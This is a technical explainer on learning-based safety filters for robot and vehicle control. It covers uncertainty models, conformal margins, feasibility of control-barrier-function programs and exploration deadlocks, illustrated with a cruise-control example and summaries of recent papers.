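In the experiments, simulated one-legged, two-legged and cheetah-like robots had to run without exceeding a set velocity. During a million training steps with five random seeds, CAPSULE had fewer violations than three algorithms that limit expected cost, but it still had some. On the cheetah task, where an episode continues after a violation, the violation counts rose for all methods. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the other algorithms had neither a dynamics model nor a filter.

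### Distributions over weights

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights and uses Bayes' rule to update it with data. Each draw from the updated distribution is a complete network, so the spread of predictions across draws can serve as the standard deviation in a margin. Calculating the updated distribution exactly is impractical for large networks, so engineers use approximations.

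Dropout approximates a Bayesian neural network by repeating the prediction, perhaps 50 times, with a random fraction p of the units switched off each time, and measuring the spread of the results. If a single unit has output z, scaled up by 1/(1 − p) when it is on to keep the average at z, its standard deviation is z√(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.1, that is a third of z, regardless of how much training data the network had. A larger network can learn to reduce the spread by distributing the calculation across many units, but the margin still depends on the engineer's choice of p.

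A Bayesian last layer treats only the final weights as uncertain. The rest of the network turns the state into a vector of D features, φ(x), and the prediction is φ(x)ᵀw. If the prior for w is Gaussian with mean m₀ and covariance σ₀²K₀, the update has an exact formula:

K = (K₀⁻¹ + ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹

m = K(Φy + K₀⁻¹m₀)

variance at x = σ₀²(1 + φ(x)ᵀKφ(x))

The columns of Φ are the features of the measured states, y contains the measurements, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the variance, the 1 stands for noise and the other term for epistemic uncertainty. K is a D × D matrix regardless of the number of measurements, so the computation per prediction does not grow with the data as it does for a GP.

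If the features depend only on the state, the model can use separate weights for the drift and for each action. The prediction is then linear in v = (1, u), and its variance is quadratic in v, so the cone program still applies. The model loses this structure if the action is also an input to the feature network.

The features determine how far from the measured gap a measurement reduces uncertainty. Suppose the only feature is the constant 1, which suits a uniform slope, and let the prior standard deviation be 2 metres and the noise 0.3 metres. After the car measures a residual of −2 metres at a gap of 30 metres, the epistemic standard deviation there is 0.30 metres, as it was for the GP. But it is also 0.30 metres at every other gap, while the GP's was 2 metres at a gap of 12 metres. With a multiplier of 2, the speed limit in the slipstream rises from 16.4 to 17.9 metres per second. The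 higher limit is better if the slope causes the whole residual, but it is dangerous if the slipstream adds another 3 metres.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning*, learn the features and the prior from earlier, similar tasks. In a new task, they update only the last layer, which models only the error in the rate of change of h. In an illustration with 10 and 20 samples from a safe trajectory, a GP with an uninformative prior labelled much of the safe area unsafe, while the pre-trained model gave a closer estimate. Their analysis assumes that some choice of last-layer weights reproduces the unknown term up to noise. For the car, the earlier tasks would have to include slipstreams or something that behaves like them.

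In *Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems*, Fan, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) built a controller that accepts any model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The controller subtracts the predicted residual from its commands, treats the remaining uncertainty as random noise, and tightens the barrier condition to account for that noise. Fan and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with probability 1, assuming that the effect of the action is known, the predicted mean is exactly right, and the standard deviation captures all remaining uncertainty.

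Treating model error as noise is optimistic, because an error like the slope's does not cancel out as gusts do. An uncorrected error of 0.5 metres per second adds up to 50 metres over 100 seconds, compared with typically about 5 metres for independent noise of that size. Fan and colleagues note that their results extend to a mean with a known error bound, but someone must again supply that bound.

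They compared three models on a simulated vehicle, retraining each after every 40 new data points. The table gives the average error in following a planned path.

| Time | No learning | GP | Dropout | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 0.580 | 0.399 | 0.408 | 0.390 |
| Second minute | 0.522 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.110 |

The three models performed about equally well, but the GP became too slow beyond 500 data points. On a one-fifth-scale car driving over sand and rocks, learning reduced the mean tracking error from 1.417 to 0.799 and the maximum error from 6.003 to 2.310. The car also stopped for an obstacle in its path, despite drift in its position estimate. Accurate tracking depends mainly on the predicted mean, so these results are weak evidence about whether the standard deviations were large enough for a safety margin.

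### When the members agree on a wrong answer

Each member's error has a part that all members share and a part specific to that member. Disagreement measures only the member-specific part. In the example with a true h of 0.02, the shared error was 0.09 and the member-specific errors were at most 0.02.

Ensemble members make the same errors because they have so much in common. Suppose five networks learn the car's residual at gaps of 25 to 40 metres, where it is always −2 metres. They may all predict about −2 metres at a gap of 12 metres, where the true residual is −5 metres. At that gap, a GP with a short length scale returns to its prior standard deviation of 2 metres. An ordinary ensemble has no such prior, so its spread in new states depends on how its networks extrapolate.

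More data do not fix some errors that all ensemble members share. A sensor that reads 1 metre too high biases every member in the same way. A missing input can also cause a shared error. If the model cannot observe whether the road is wet and the data come from dry days, all members will agree on the dry-road braking distance even when the road is wet. An RL policy makes the problem worse because it tends to find actions that every member overrates.

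An engineer can check the standard deviations by counting how often the true value in held-out data lies within two standard deviations of the prediction. If the share is 80 per cent instead of 95, a larger multiplier will correct the average coverage. The check doesn't apply to the slipstream unless the held-out data include it.

### What conformal prediction adds

Conformal prediction turns this check into a guarantee. The engineer sets aside n transitions that the model did not train on. The program scores each transition by subtracting the measured h from the predicted h, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The margin q is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and δ is the permitted failure rate.

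The guarantee requires the new transition to be exchangeable with the n old ones, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, apart from ties, so it exceeds q with probability at most δ. For n = 99 and δ = 0.05, q is the 95th lowest score. With fewer than 19 old transitions, no finite margin guarantees 95 per cent coverage. For 100 steps, the union bound required a failure rate of 0.0005 per step, which takes at least 1,999 old transitions.

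The argument doesn't require a kernel, a norm bound or a correct network, because a less accurate model gets a wider margin. To keep a margin that varies by state, the engineer can divide each score by the ensemble's standard deviation, which makes q a calibrated multiplier. In the five-member example, the filter would reject the action if q were above 2.9.

The guarantee holds on average over transitions. If 5 per cent of the driving takes place in a slipstream, a margin can fail every time there and still achieve 95 per cent coverage, provided it always holds on the open road.

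*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to trust an ensemble. Its method, OA-CBF, takes the dynamics as given and adapts the parameters of the barrier condition, which play the role of η. A higher η allows faster progress. At a gap of 30 metres, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise the car's speed limit from 24 to 30 metres per second. Near an obstacle, however, a high η can leave the filter without a permitted action.

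OA-CBF samples candidate parameters, and an ensemble trained on simulated runs predicts each candidate's risk and progress over a short horizon. A first check, calibrated by conformal prediction, rejects candidates on which the ensemble members disagree too much. A second rejects candidates whose conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, is too high. The controller then uses the remaining candidate with the most predicted progress. In simulations of five vehicles, including quadrotors and a vertical take-off aircraft, Kim and colleagues report that the controller was less conservative than with fixed parameters and had low but nonzero rates of collision and infeasibility.

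A gate requires less of the ensemble than a margin does, because the disagreement only has to be larger for bad predictions than for good ones, and its exact size does not matter. A gate still accepts a wrong prediction if all members agree on it.

### Why a changing policy breaks the guarantee

Suppose the calibration data come from a policy that keeps gaps of 25 to 40 metres, and they give a margin of 0.5 metres. The next policy keeps a gap of 12 metres, where the model's error is 3 metres. The new score will almost certainly be the highest, so the argument that it is equally likely to take any position in the ranking fails. Even with a fixed policy, successive time steps are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before.

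OA-CBF limits the problem by calibrating before deployment and keeping its ensemble fixed. But choosing the candidate with the most predicted progress still favours optimistic errors, and new surroundings can differ from the simulated ones. An RL agent could recalibrate after every policy update, but it would have to rely on the old margin while collecting the new data. Reweighting the old data to resemble the new policy's data works only for transitions that the old policy also produced.

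PECTS avoids the exchangeability assumption by assuming error bounds instead. Zhou and colleagues, whose margin is a high quantile of past prediction errors, keep adjusting that quantile as the errors arrive. A simple rule of this kind changes the margin q after every step:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + γ(mₜ − δ)

Here mₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

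average of mₜ = δ + (q_T₊₁ − q₁)/(γT)

If the margin stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero, so the long-run failure rate approaches δ whatever the policy does. The result holds without exchangeability, but it does not limit the probability of failure at any particular step.

With γ = 0.1 metres and δ = 0.05, each failure widens the car's margin by 0.095 metres and each success narrows it by 0.005. If the car enters the slipstream with a margin of 0.5 metres and needs 3, the margin fails every second for 27 seconds before it is wide enough. Once the car is back on the open road, the margin takes 513 seconds to shrink back to 0.5 metres. If the car then enters the slipstream again, the cycle repeats. The failure rate over each cycle is exactly 5 per cent, but every failure happens in the slipstream.

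## When does the tightened condition leave no permitted action?

With a norm bound of 10, the speed limit for the car at a gap of 12 metres was −5.9 metres per second, so a car that cannot reverse in traffic has no permitted action. The margin in that example was the same for every action, so driving more slowly always helped, and the filter failed only because the car could not go slowly enough. When the effect of the action is uncertain, a filter can have no permitted action even if the motors and brakes are infinitely strong.

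### Why a larger action can make things worse

Suppose a driver thinks a pedal is probably the brake but isn't sure. Pressing it harder slows the car more if the driver is right and speeds it up more if the driver is wrong, so both the expected braking and the uncertainty grow with the force on the pedal.

The cone constraint for a Gaussian process (GP) with uncertain action effects expresses this trade-off:

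β‖G[1; u]‖ ≤ v + wu

The right side is the prediction. The number v is the predicted rate of change of h without any action, plus α(h), and w is the predicted change in that rate per unit of action. Both include the GP's corrections to the nominal model. (Earlier, v stood for the vector of a 1 followed by the actions, which is written [1; u] here.) The left side is the margin, which is β standard deviations of the predicted rate under action u. G is again the square root of the GP's covariance matrix C.

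With a single action and independent errors, the constraint becomes

β√(σ_f² + σ_g²u²) ≤ v + wu

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the drift and σ_g that of the action's effect. Let β = 2, w = 1 and σ_f = 0.5. The model predicts that h falls by 1 per second without any action, and α(h) = h, so v = h − 1.

At the edge of the safe set, h is 0 and v is −1. A filter that ignored uncertainty would require only u ≥ 1, enough to cancel the drift. With σ_g = 0.3, squaring both sides of the tightened condition gives 1 + 0.36u² ≤ (u − 1)², which holds for u ≥ 3.125. Each extra unit of action adds 1 to the prediction and at most 0.6 to the margin, so the prediction eventually reaches the margin.

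With σ_g = 0.6, no action satisfies the tightened condition. Each extra unit of action adds as much as 1.2 to the margin. The prediction comes closest to satisfying the condition at u = 1.26, where it falls short by 1.55. At u = 5, it falls short by 2.08.

Deep inside the set, at h = 2.5 and v = 1.5, doing nothing (u = 0) has a margin of 1, so it passes even with σ_g = 0.6. The permitted actions run from −0.39 to 7.2. The model predicts that an action of 8 raises h, but the action fails because the model is uncertain enough that it could lower h instead.

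### The feasibility theorem

Castañeda and colleagues worked out exactly when the constraint has a solution. Their necessary condition is

[v w] C⁻¹ [v w]ᵀ ≥ β²

It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the prediction v + wu is at most ‖G[1; u]‖ times the square root of the left side. If that square root is below β, the margin exceeds the prediction for every action.

In the example, the left side is v²/σ_f² + w²/σ_g². At the edge with σ_g = 0.6, it equals 4 + 2.8 = 6.8, which is more than β² = 4, although no action is permitted. Squaring v removes its sign, so the model's confidence that doing nothing would violate the barrier condition adds 4 to the left side.

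The sufficient condition concerns only the action. Let C_u be the part of C that describes uncertainty about the effects of the actions, and let

F = β²C_u − wᵀw

If λ†, the smallest eigenvalue of F, is negative, some action satisfies the tightened condition. For an action with one component, λ† = β²σ_g² − w², which is negative when βσ_g < |w|. With β = 2 and w = 1, λ† is −0.64 for σ_g = 0.3 and 0.44 for σ_g = 0.6. For λ† to be negative with β = 2, the standard deviation of the action's effect must be less than half the size of the effect. With the multiplier of 410 from the uniform bound, it must be less than a quarter of one per cent of that size.

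For several actions, λ† < 0 means that the predicted effect exceeds β standard deviations in some direction, or equivalently that wC_u⁻¹wᵀ > β². Suppose a second actuator has a predicted effect of 0.8 and the same uncertainty of 0.6, independent of the first. The two actuators contribute 2.8 and 1.8 to the left side. Each is below β² = 4, but their sum of 4.6 is above it. Two poorly understood actuators can therefore provide a permitted action together even if neither could alone, because their errors are unlikely to both be unfavorable at once.

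To state the full theorem, write r for β times the first column of G and Q for β times the remaining columns, so that the constraint reads ‖r + Qu‖ ≤ v + wu. A permitted action exists exactly when the necessary condition holds and one of these is true:

1. λ† < 0.
2. λ† > 0 and v − wF⁻¹(Qᵀr − wᵀv) ≥ 0.
3. λ† = 0 and v − w(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀr > 0.

In case 1, the permitted actions extend without limit in some direction. In case 2, they form a bounded region, which is an interval for one action and a filled ellipse for two. The expression in case 2 is the prediction v + wu at the action that minimises the squared margin minus the squared prediction. It must be non-negative because squaring discards the sign of the prediction. At the edge with σ_g = 0.6, it is −1 − 1/0.44 = −3.3, so no action passes. At h = 2.5, it is 4.9. Case 3 is the boundary between the other two, and its expression is the prediction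 at the action with the smallest margin.

### What actuator limits change

The proof of case 1 chooses an action in the right direction and makes it as large as necessary. At the edge of the example's safe set, the smallest permitted action is 2/(1 − 4σ_g²), which grows quickly as λ† approaches zero:

| σ_g | λ† | Smallest permitted action at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.64 | 3.1 |
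| 0.4 | −0.36 | 5.6 |
| 0.45 | −0.19 | 10.5 |
| 0.49 | −0.04 | 50.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | none |

If the actuator can deliver at most 3, the case with σ_g = 0.3 has no solution, even though the theorem guarantees one. This limit lowers the largest tolerable σ_g at the edge from just under 0.5 to 0.29. The problem is worse for the pair of weak actuators, because the smallest permitted combination at the edge is 10 for the first and 8 for the second.

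For known limits, *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a signed feasibility margin for a system with one shared input. The margin is the smallest upper bound on the input minus the largest lower bound, counting both the actuator and the safety constraints. In the example with a limit of 3, the margin is 3 − 3.125 = −0.125, so no input is permitted. A controller that tracks the margin can detect that its remaining authority is shrinking before the margin reaches zero.

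*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) gives a test for whether a team of robots has a permitted set of actions. Such a set exists exactly when, for every choice of weights, the weighted sum of what the safety constraints require is no more than the most that the robots' actuators can contribute under the same weights. According to the paper, passing the test at one instant doesn't by itself guarantee a permitted action later in the trajectory.

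### Permitted now, forbidden a moment later

The theorem of Castañeda and colleagues has the same restriction. It establishes pointwise feasibility, which means that a permitted action exists in one given state, but a controller needs recursive feasibility, which means that one exists in every state the system will reach.

In the example with σ_g = 0.6, the filter has a permitted action whenever v is at least 0.55, which means h ≥ 1.55. Suppose the true drift is −1.3 instead of −1, an error well within the margin, and the action has its predicted effect. If the policy proposes no action, the filter applies the smallest correction that satisfies the tightened condition. This correction grows as h falls and reaches 1.26 at h = 1.55, slightly less than the 1.3 needed to stop h from falling. The system then enters states where no action satisfies the condition, even though every earlier action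 did and the system is still well inside the safe set.

This is why Castañeda and colleagues regard feasibility as fragile when λ† is not negative. The filter then depends on states in which doing almost nothing is safe, and the system may drift out of them. A learner ends up without a negative λ† because, far from the edge of the safe set, it collects data mostly on actions that help performance and hardly any on braking. Their later algorithm collects data on the safe direction early enough to keep λ† negative.

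For linear systems with input limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) certifies a whole region of states and proves that the filter stays feasible for all time if the system starts there. A learner with a Gaussian process model cannot certify such a region in advance because its margins change with every new measurement.

### Running out of actions in the cruise-control simulation

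In the 2021 cruise-control simulation, the nominal model assumed a mass of 1,650 kilograms, half the true value. Since h is the gap minus 1.8 times the speed, each newton of braking raises the rate of change of h by 1.8/1650 = 0.00109 in the nominal model, twice the true effect. With β = 2, a prior σ_g of at least 0.00027 covers this error. But before any data arrive, λ† is negative only if σ_g is below 0.00055. Doubling the smallest adequate σ_g as a precaution would therefore leave no guarantee, at the start, that braking could satisfy the condition.

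Castañeda and colleagues stopped each run of the cone program when no action satisfied the tightened condition. The region of states with a permitted action grew with each episode, and after seven episodes it contained the whole run.

Their program does not limit the wheel force. At 24 metres per second behind a car travelling at 14, the barrier condition at the edge requires a deceleration of 10/1.8 = 5.6 metres per second squared, ignoring rolling resistance. A margin that raised this by half would require 8.3, more than the brakes in the earlier braking example could deliver.

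When the filter finds no permitted action, stopping is a good response in a simulator. A slow wheeled robot in an empty room can also halt, though this leaves its task unfinished. A drone cannot simply halt, and a real car travelling at 24 metres per second keeps moving unless it brakes, which is the action whose effect is uncertain.

### Relaxing the condition

A slack variable lets the program return an action in every state, as in RL-CBF, but without a guarantee in the states where the model is too uncertain to provide one. At the edge with σ_g = 0.6, a heavy penalty on slack leads to u = 1.26, the action that falls short of the condition by the least. This choice is sensible under the model's mean prediction, in which h rises by 0.26 per second, but in the worst case within the margin h falls by 1.55 per second. As h falls, the required slack grows, from 1.55 at the edge to 2.55 at h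 = −1. RL-CBF's bound guarantees a somewhat larger set only if the slack has a maximum, and here it has none.

In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) accept that the tightened condition sometimes leaves no permitted action, and they treat slack as a diagnostic. Their model converts the state into a longer list of features that evolve almost linearly, which keeps the barrier condition linear in the action. The margin ρ is the same in every state and equals a high quantile of the model's errors in h on held-out data. At the edge of the safe set, the filter therefore permits only actions that raise the predicted h by at least ρ in one step. If ρ is 0.05 and no action can raise the predicted h by more than 0.02, the filter needs slack every time the system reaches the edge.

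Kushwaha and Biron's experiments follow this pattern. On two cart-pole tasks, the filtered agent had no violations and earned at least as much reward as an unfiltered one. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, ρ was large, the filter used slack frequently, and it reduced violations only in some settings. An engineer can anticipate this problem by computing ρ before training. Kushwaha and Biron also attribute the robot results to the barrier functions, which limited velocity without accounting for how slowly the joint motors can change it.

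When a program includes slack, how often the solver finds a solution is weak evidence of safety. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that its program was feasible at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test. The program allows slack only in the barrier conditions, not in the actuator limits, so the vehicle could carry out every command. But a program built this way is meant to have a solution in every state, even when the barrier conditions don't fully hold. How often the slack was above zero, and by how much, is more informative.

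*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* scales its slack by a standard deviation, which relaxes the constraint more where uncertainty is higher. The filter can then still return an action in unfamiliar states, but those are the states where a margin is meant to be strictest. Kumar and colleagues made a similar concession by lowering the confidence multiplier in episodes where no action passed.

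### Keeping a plan for the way back

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, also allow an action only if the controller has already computed a way to return to safety afterwards. Their method needs a terminal set, a region in which a known backup controller can satisfy all the constraints from then on. For a car, they suggest the centre of the lane as the terminal set and a simple controller that keeps the car there.

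At every step, the program plans a sequence of T actions. A GP predicts the states they lead to, and the program encloses the possible states at each future step in an ellipsoid. It computes the next ellipsoid by passing the current one through a linear approximation of the model, then enlarging the result to cover the GP's uncertainty and the approximation error. All the ellipsoids must lie within the safety limits, and the last must also lie within the terminal set. The actuators must be able to deliver every planned action.

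The controller executes only the first action and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the old one and hands over to the backup controller when that plan ends. Suppose the following car plans to accelerate for one second and brake for four, ending at a comfortable gap and a matched speed. If the controller finds no new plan that meets its constraints after the first second, the car brakes for four seconds as planned.

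Koller and colleagues don't prove that a new plan will exist at each step. When the horizon moves ahead one step, the plan needs one more action at the end that leads into the terminal set again, and that action may not exist. Their safety theorem relies on the stored plan instead. If the GP's intervals hold jointly for all the predictions and the system starts in the terminal set, the stored plan is always safe to finish, so the system satisfies its constraints for all time with probability at least 1 − δ. New data can't invalidate an old plan, because the intervals have to hold for every data size at once.

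The method therefore depends on β just as the GP filter does, and its uncertainty accumulates over T steps. Koller and colleagues found that the ellipsoids can quickly become unreasonably large if the agent follows a fixed list of actions. They instead plan feedback rules that steer the state back towards the centre of each ellipsoid. Even so, the agent can only go to states from which it can provably return within T steps.

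A short return plan is also a poor guide to reward. An emergency stop may take a second or two, while the benefit of taking a bend well appears only later. Koller and colleagues therefore plan two trajectories that share their first action, one for returning to safety and one for long-term performance.

Someone still has to supply the terminal set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports that its results depend critically on the backup controller and the size of its verified region. For a simulated hopping robot, the backup was a linear controller designed around a single equilibrium. The paper calls verifying large enough regions for robots with contacts and strongly nonlinear motion an open challenge.

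### Redesigning the safe set

The last response changes h so that the states without a permitted action no longer count as safe. The car's h does this through a braking distance added by hand, while Wei and Liu use a computer to search for a suitable safety index before the system runs. Backup control barrier functions make the change while the system runs. As *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes them, they need a small backup set and a backup controller that can keep the system in that set without exceeding the actuator limits. At each moment, the program simulates the system under the backup controller, starting from the current state. The new safe set contains the states from which this simulation reaches the backup set within time T without leaving the original safe set.

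In every such state, at least the backup controller's own action is available. If the simulation is accurate, recursive feasibility under input limits follows. Unlike Koller and colleagues' stored plan, the backup is normally only a reference for the barrier condition, and the filter may choose any action that keeps a return possible.

If the model is wrong, the simulated return is wrong too. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) study systems with a few unknown coefficients, such as a mass or a drag constant, in both the drift and the effect of the action. An estimator updates the coefficients during the run and bounds the remaining error in each. The method converts these bounds into a bound on the simulated trajectory, which it uses to tighten the safe set.

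That conversion gives a large error bound over long horizons, because an early error in the state causes further errors. If errors in the coefficients can change the state by up to 0.1 per second, and the system's Lipschitz constant is 1 per second, the bound on the state error is 0.17 after one second and 1.9 after three. A longer simulation therefore can leave the safe set empty when the model is uncertain, even though it enlarges the set when the model is exact.

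The tightening also removes the guarantee that the program has a solution, because the backup controller keeps the system inside the original set of recoverable states but not necessarily inside the tightened one. Daş and colleagues acknowledge this. When the program has no solution, they switch to the backup controller, which they assume works for every value the coefficients might take. They leave certifying the program's feasibility to future work.

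The test used a simulated planar quadrotor that had to approach a wall without flying too low. The quadrotor was about 59 per cent heavier than the nominal model assumed, and five other coefficients were uncertain. The ordinary backup method intervened too late and broke the altitude limit because it overestimated how quickly the quadrotor could climb. The adaptive version stayed within all the limits, and its error bounds shrank during the flight. This was a single simulated scenario, and the estimator's error bound relies on noise-free measurements and on known formulas for how each coefficient affects the motion. The method would be harder to apply to an effect whose form is unknown, such as a slipstream.

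## What if the margin forbids the data that would shrink it?

A learner shrinks its margin by taking actions and recording the results, but the safety filter allows only actions that pass with the current margin. An exploration deadlock occurs when the margin forbids the actions whose outcomes would shrink it. The driver who is unsure which pedal is the brake could find out by pressing one, but the filter forbids this until the driver knows.

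### One test, made early

In the example with no permitted action at the edge, the model predicts a drift of −1, with a standard deviation of σ_f = 0.5, and an effect of 1 per unit of action, with a standard deviation of σ_g = 0.6. The multiplier is 2. At h = 2.5, actions from −0.39 to 7.2 pass. Suppose the drift and the effect of the action are the same in every state, so a measurement at h = 2.5 is as informative about the edge as a measurement at the edge would be.

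If the policy proposes no action, each measurement is the drift plus noise and contains no information about the action's effect. After thousands of measurements, the agent knows the drift almost exactly, but σ_g is still 0.6. The tightened condition at the edge is then 1.2u ≤ u − 1 for a positive action u, which has no solution.

Knowing the drift precisely also removes the early corrections that serve as a warning. With σ_f = 0.5, the filter starts to require a positive action at h = 2, and each correction gives the learner some data on the action's effect. With σ_f near zero, a zero action passes the filter down to h = 1, but just below that every action fails. An idle agent falls from h = 2.5 to h = 1 in 1.5 seconds without any intervention from the filter.

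Now suppose that the agent tries u = 1 at h = 2.5, where this action passes, and that the measurement noise has variance σₙ² = 0.01. The variance of the action's effect becomes

σ_g² − σ_g⁴u² / (σ_f² + σ_g²u² + σₙ²) = 0.36 − 0.1296/0.62 = 0.151

so σ_g falls to 0.39. If the measured rate equals the predicted one, the mean estimates stay the same, and λ†, which guarantees a permitted action when it is negative, drops from 0.44 to −0.40. The edge now permits any action of at least 1.38. Other tests give other results:

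| Test action at h = 2.5 | σ_g afterwards | Smallest permitted action at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | none |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 1.75 |

The strongest test, u = 7, measures the action's effect most precisely, but it leaves a stricter requirement at the edge than a test at u = 1. Each measurement gives the sum of the drift and the action's contribution, and at u = 7 the drift is a small part of that sum. The most useful test is therefore close to the action the agent will need later.

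The agent has to run the test before it gets too close to the edge. Once it knows the drift, the largest permitted action is 5(h − 1), which is 7.5 at h = 2.5, 0.5 at h = 1.1 and zero at h = 1. One test may not be enough. If the measured rate is one standard deviation (0.78) below the prediction, the learner attributes part of the shortfall to the action. Its estimate of the action's effect drops from 1 to 0.55, λ† stays positive, and there is still no permitted action at the edge.

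An RL policy rarely proposes exactly zero, because it adds random noise to its actions. Ten actions scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 would lower σ_g to about 0.16 in this example, so ordinary exploration noise can resolve a deadlock by accident. It can't if the safe action uses a different actuator, since varying the throttle slightly gives no information about the brakes. The noise also usually shrinks as the policy converges. If training penalises the filter's corrections, as in the remedy for action aliasing, the policy also learns to avoid the uncertain actions that the filter would correct.

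### Testing the brakes before they are needed

Castañeda and colleagues designed an algorithm that runs such tests deliberately. At every time step, the controller does the following:

1. It computes λ† for the current state from all the data so far.
2. If λ† is below a threshold slightly under zero, it applies the action from the cone program, which stays as close as possible to what the policy wants.
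3. If λ† has reached the threshold, it applies an action in the backup direction instead. This is the direction in which the predicted effect on h most clearly exceeds the uncertainty, and for the car it means braking.
4. It measures how h responded to the test and adds the result to the Gaussian process (GP).

The controller also records a measurement at regular intervals, whether or not it has run a test, so that the model improves for the actions the policy tends to take.

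The backup action passes the tightened condition because λ† is still slightly negative when the test begins. The test then lowers λ† again, since a large enough action can reduce the remaining uncertainty in its own direction as far as needed, as the last rows of the table show. The smallest permitted action grows quickly as λ† approaches zero, so setting the threshold just below zero risks a violent test if the system is already near the edge. A lower threshold triggers earlier and milder tests but interrupts the policy more often.

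Castañeda and colleagues ran the algorithm on their simulated cruise control. The car started at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind the slower one. Without prior data, the algorithm kept λ† negative and the headway safe throughout. To do so, it braked occasionally while the car was still far from the one in front, which slowed the car's approach to the target speed. When they gave the algorithm an informative data set beforehand, it never needed a test.

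The same controller without the tests failed. It still took measurements at regular intervals, but nearly all of them described acceleration. λ† soon became positive, and when the car neared the other one and had to brake, the cone program had no solution. The comparison isolates the effect of the tests, but it consists of example trajectories in a system with two state variables and one action. The journal version, *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2025), reports two experiments, both in simulation.

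Apart from smoothness conditions and the norm bound behind the multiplier β, Castañeda and colleagues' proof that the safe set is forward invariant assumes that:

- h is a valid control barrier function for the true system, not just for the nominal model.
- λ† is negative at the start, so the agent already knows one safe direction, from a good nominal model or from a few measurements near the starting state.
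- The action affects the rate of change of h in every state, and the predicted effect never becomes zero during the run.
- A test does not change the prediction so much that the direction just tested has no predicted effect on h at all.
- Actions can be as large as necessary.

The example with σ_g = 0.6 violates the second assumption. Its λ† starts at 0.44, so the theorem would not apply until someone had made the first measurement. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy on a real machine. If the brakes are weak, a test at full force may not reduce the uncertainty enough, and the next test may not either.

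The controller must also detect in time that λ† has reached the threshold. Dai, Lederer and colleagues (2023) point out that such guarantees depend on evaluating the trigger at arbitrary times, which is generally impossible in practice. If a controller runs 50 times per second, λ† can be past the threshold for up to 0.02 seconds before the controller responds, and longer if updating the GP takes time.

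Castañeda and colleagues recommend discarding some measurements when the GP becomes too slow to run in real time. If those include the braking tests, λ† rises and the car has to test its brakes again. RL-CBF also discards old data but doesn't monitor λ†, so it could lose its data on a safe action and not detect the loss until it needed that action.

### Exploring after the filter has run out of actions

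*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the deadlock happen, then uses the remaining distance to the edge of the safe set to escape. The method uses ideas from bandit algorithms, which look for the best of many options by trying them. It respects limits on the actions and needs neither a backup controller nor a nominal model.

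For each action, the GP gives a lower bound (mean minus margin) and an upper bound (mean plus margin) on the rate of change of h. The filter permits an action if its lower bound is at least −α(h) + ε/2, where the constant ε comes from the assumption that, in the true system, every state has an available action whose rate is at least −α(h) + ε. When no action passes the filter, the controller applies the action with the highest upper bound for a time Δt, measures the response, updates the GP and checks the filter again.

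Optimism guarantees that every test is informative. Suppose that the bounds hold and no action passes the filter. Some action has a true rate of at least −α(h) + ε, so the chosen action, which has the highest upper bound, must have an upper bound at least that large. Its lower bound is below −α(h) + ε/2, because otherwise it would pass the filter. The controller therefore only tests actions whose bounds are more than ε/2 apart. Each test removes a minimum amount of uncertainty, so only a finite number can occur before some action passes.

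In the example, let ε be 1 and the actuator range be −3 to 3. The filter now runs out of permitted actions at h = 2.05, slightly earlier than before because of the extra ε/2. The upper bound is 5.7 for an action of 3 and −0.3 for an action of −3, so the controller applies 3, the full action in the direction that is probably right. If the prediction is correct, h rises by 2 per second during the test, and one measurement is enough to give the filter a permitted action.

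Suppose instead that the action works backwards, with a true effect of −1. The interval doesn't cover this value, which is 3.3 standard deviations from the estimate, but the rule still recovers. During the first test, h falls by 4 per second. The learner then estimates the effect at −0.85, so the next test is a full push the other way, and h rises by 2 per second. The mistake lowers h by 0.04 if each test lasts 0.01 seconds, but if each lasts one second, h falls from 2.05 to about −2 before the controller has learned anything.

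The guarantee of Capone and colleagues therefore depends on speed. Their theorem bounds the number of tests by

N > 32β²L_h²γ / (ε² ln(1 + 1/σₙ²))

for a single state variable, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h and γ is the maximum information gain of N measurements. All N tests must fit into the time that the system needs, at its top speed, to use up its remaining distance. The paper prints the resulting inequality for Δt the wrong way round, as a minimum, but its explanation asks for fast sampling. With β = 5, γ = 10, ε = 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and Lipschitz constants of 1, the bound is about 1,700 tests. If h can fall by up to 4 per second, the agent would have to run about 7,000 tests per second.

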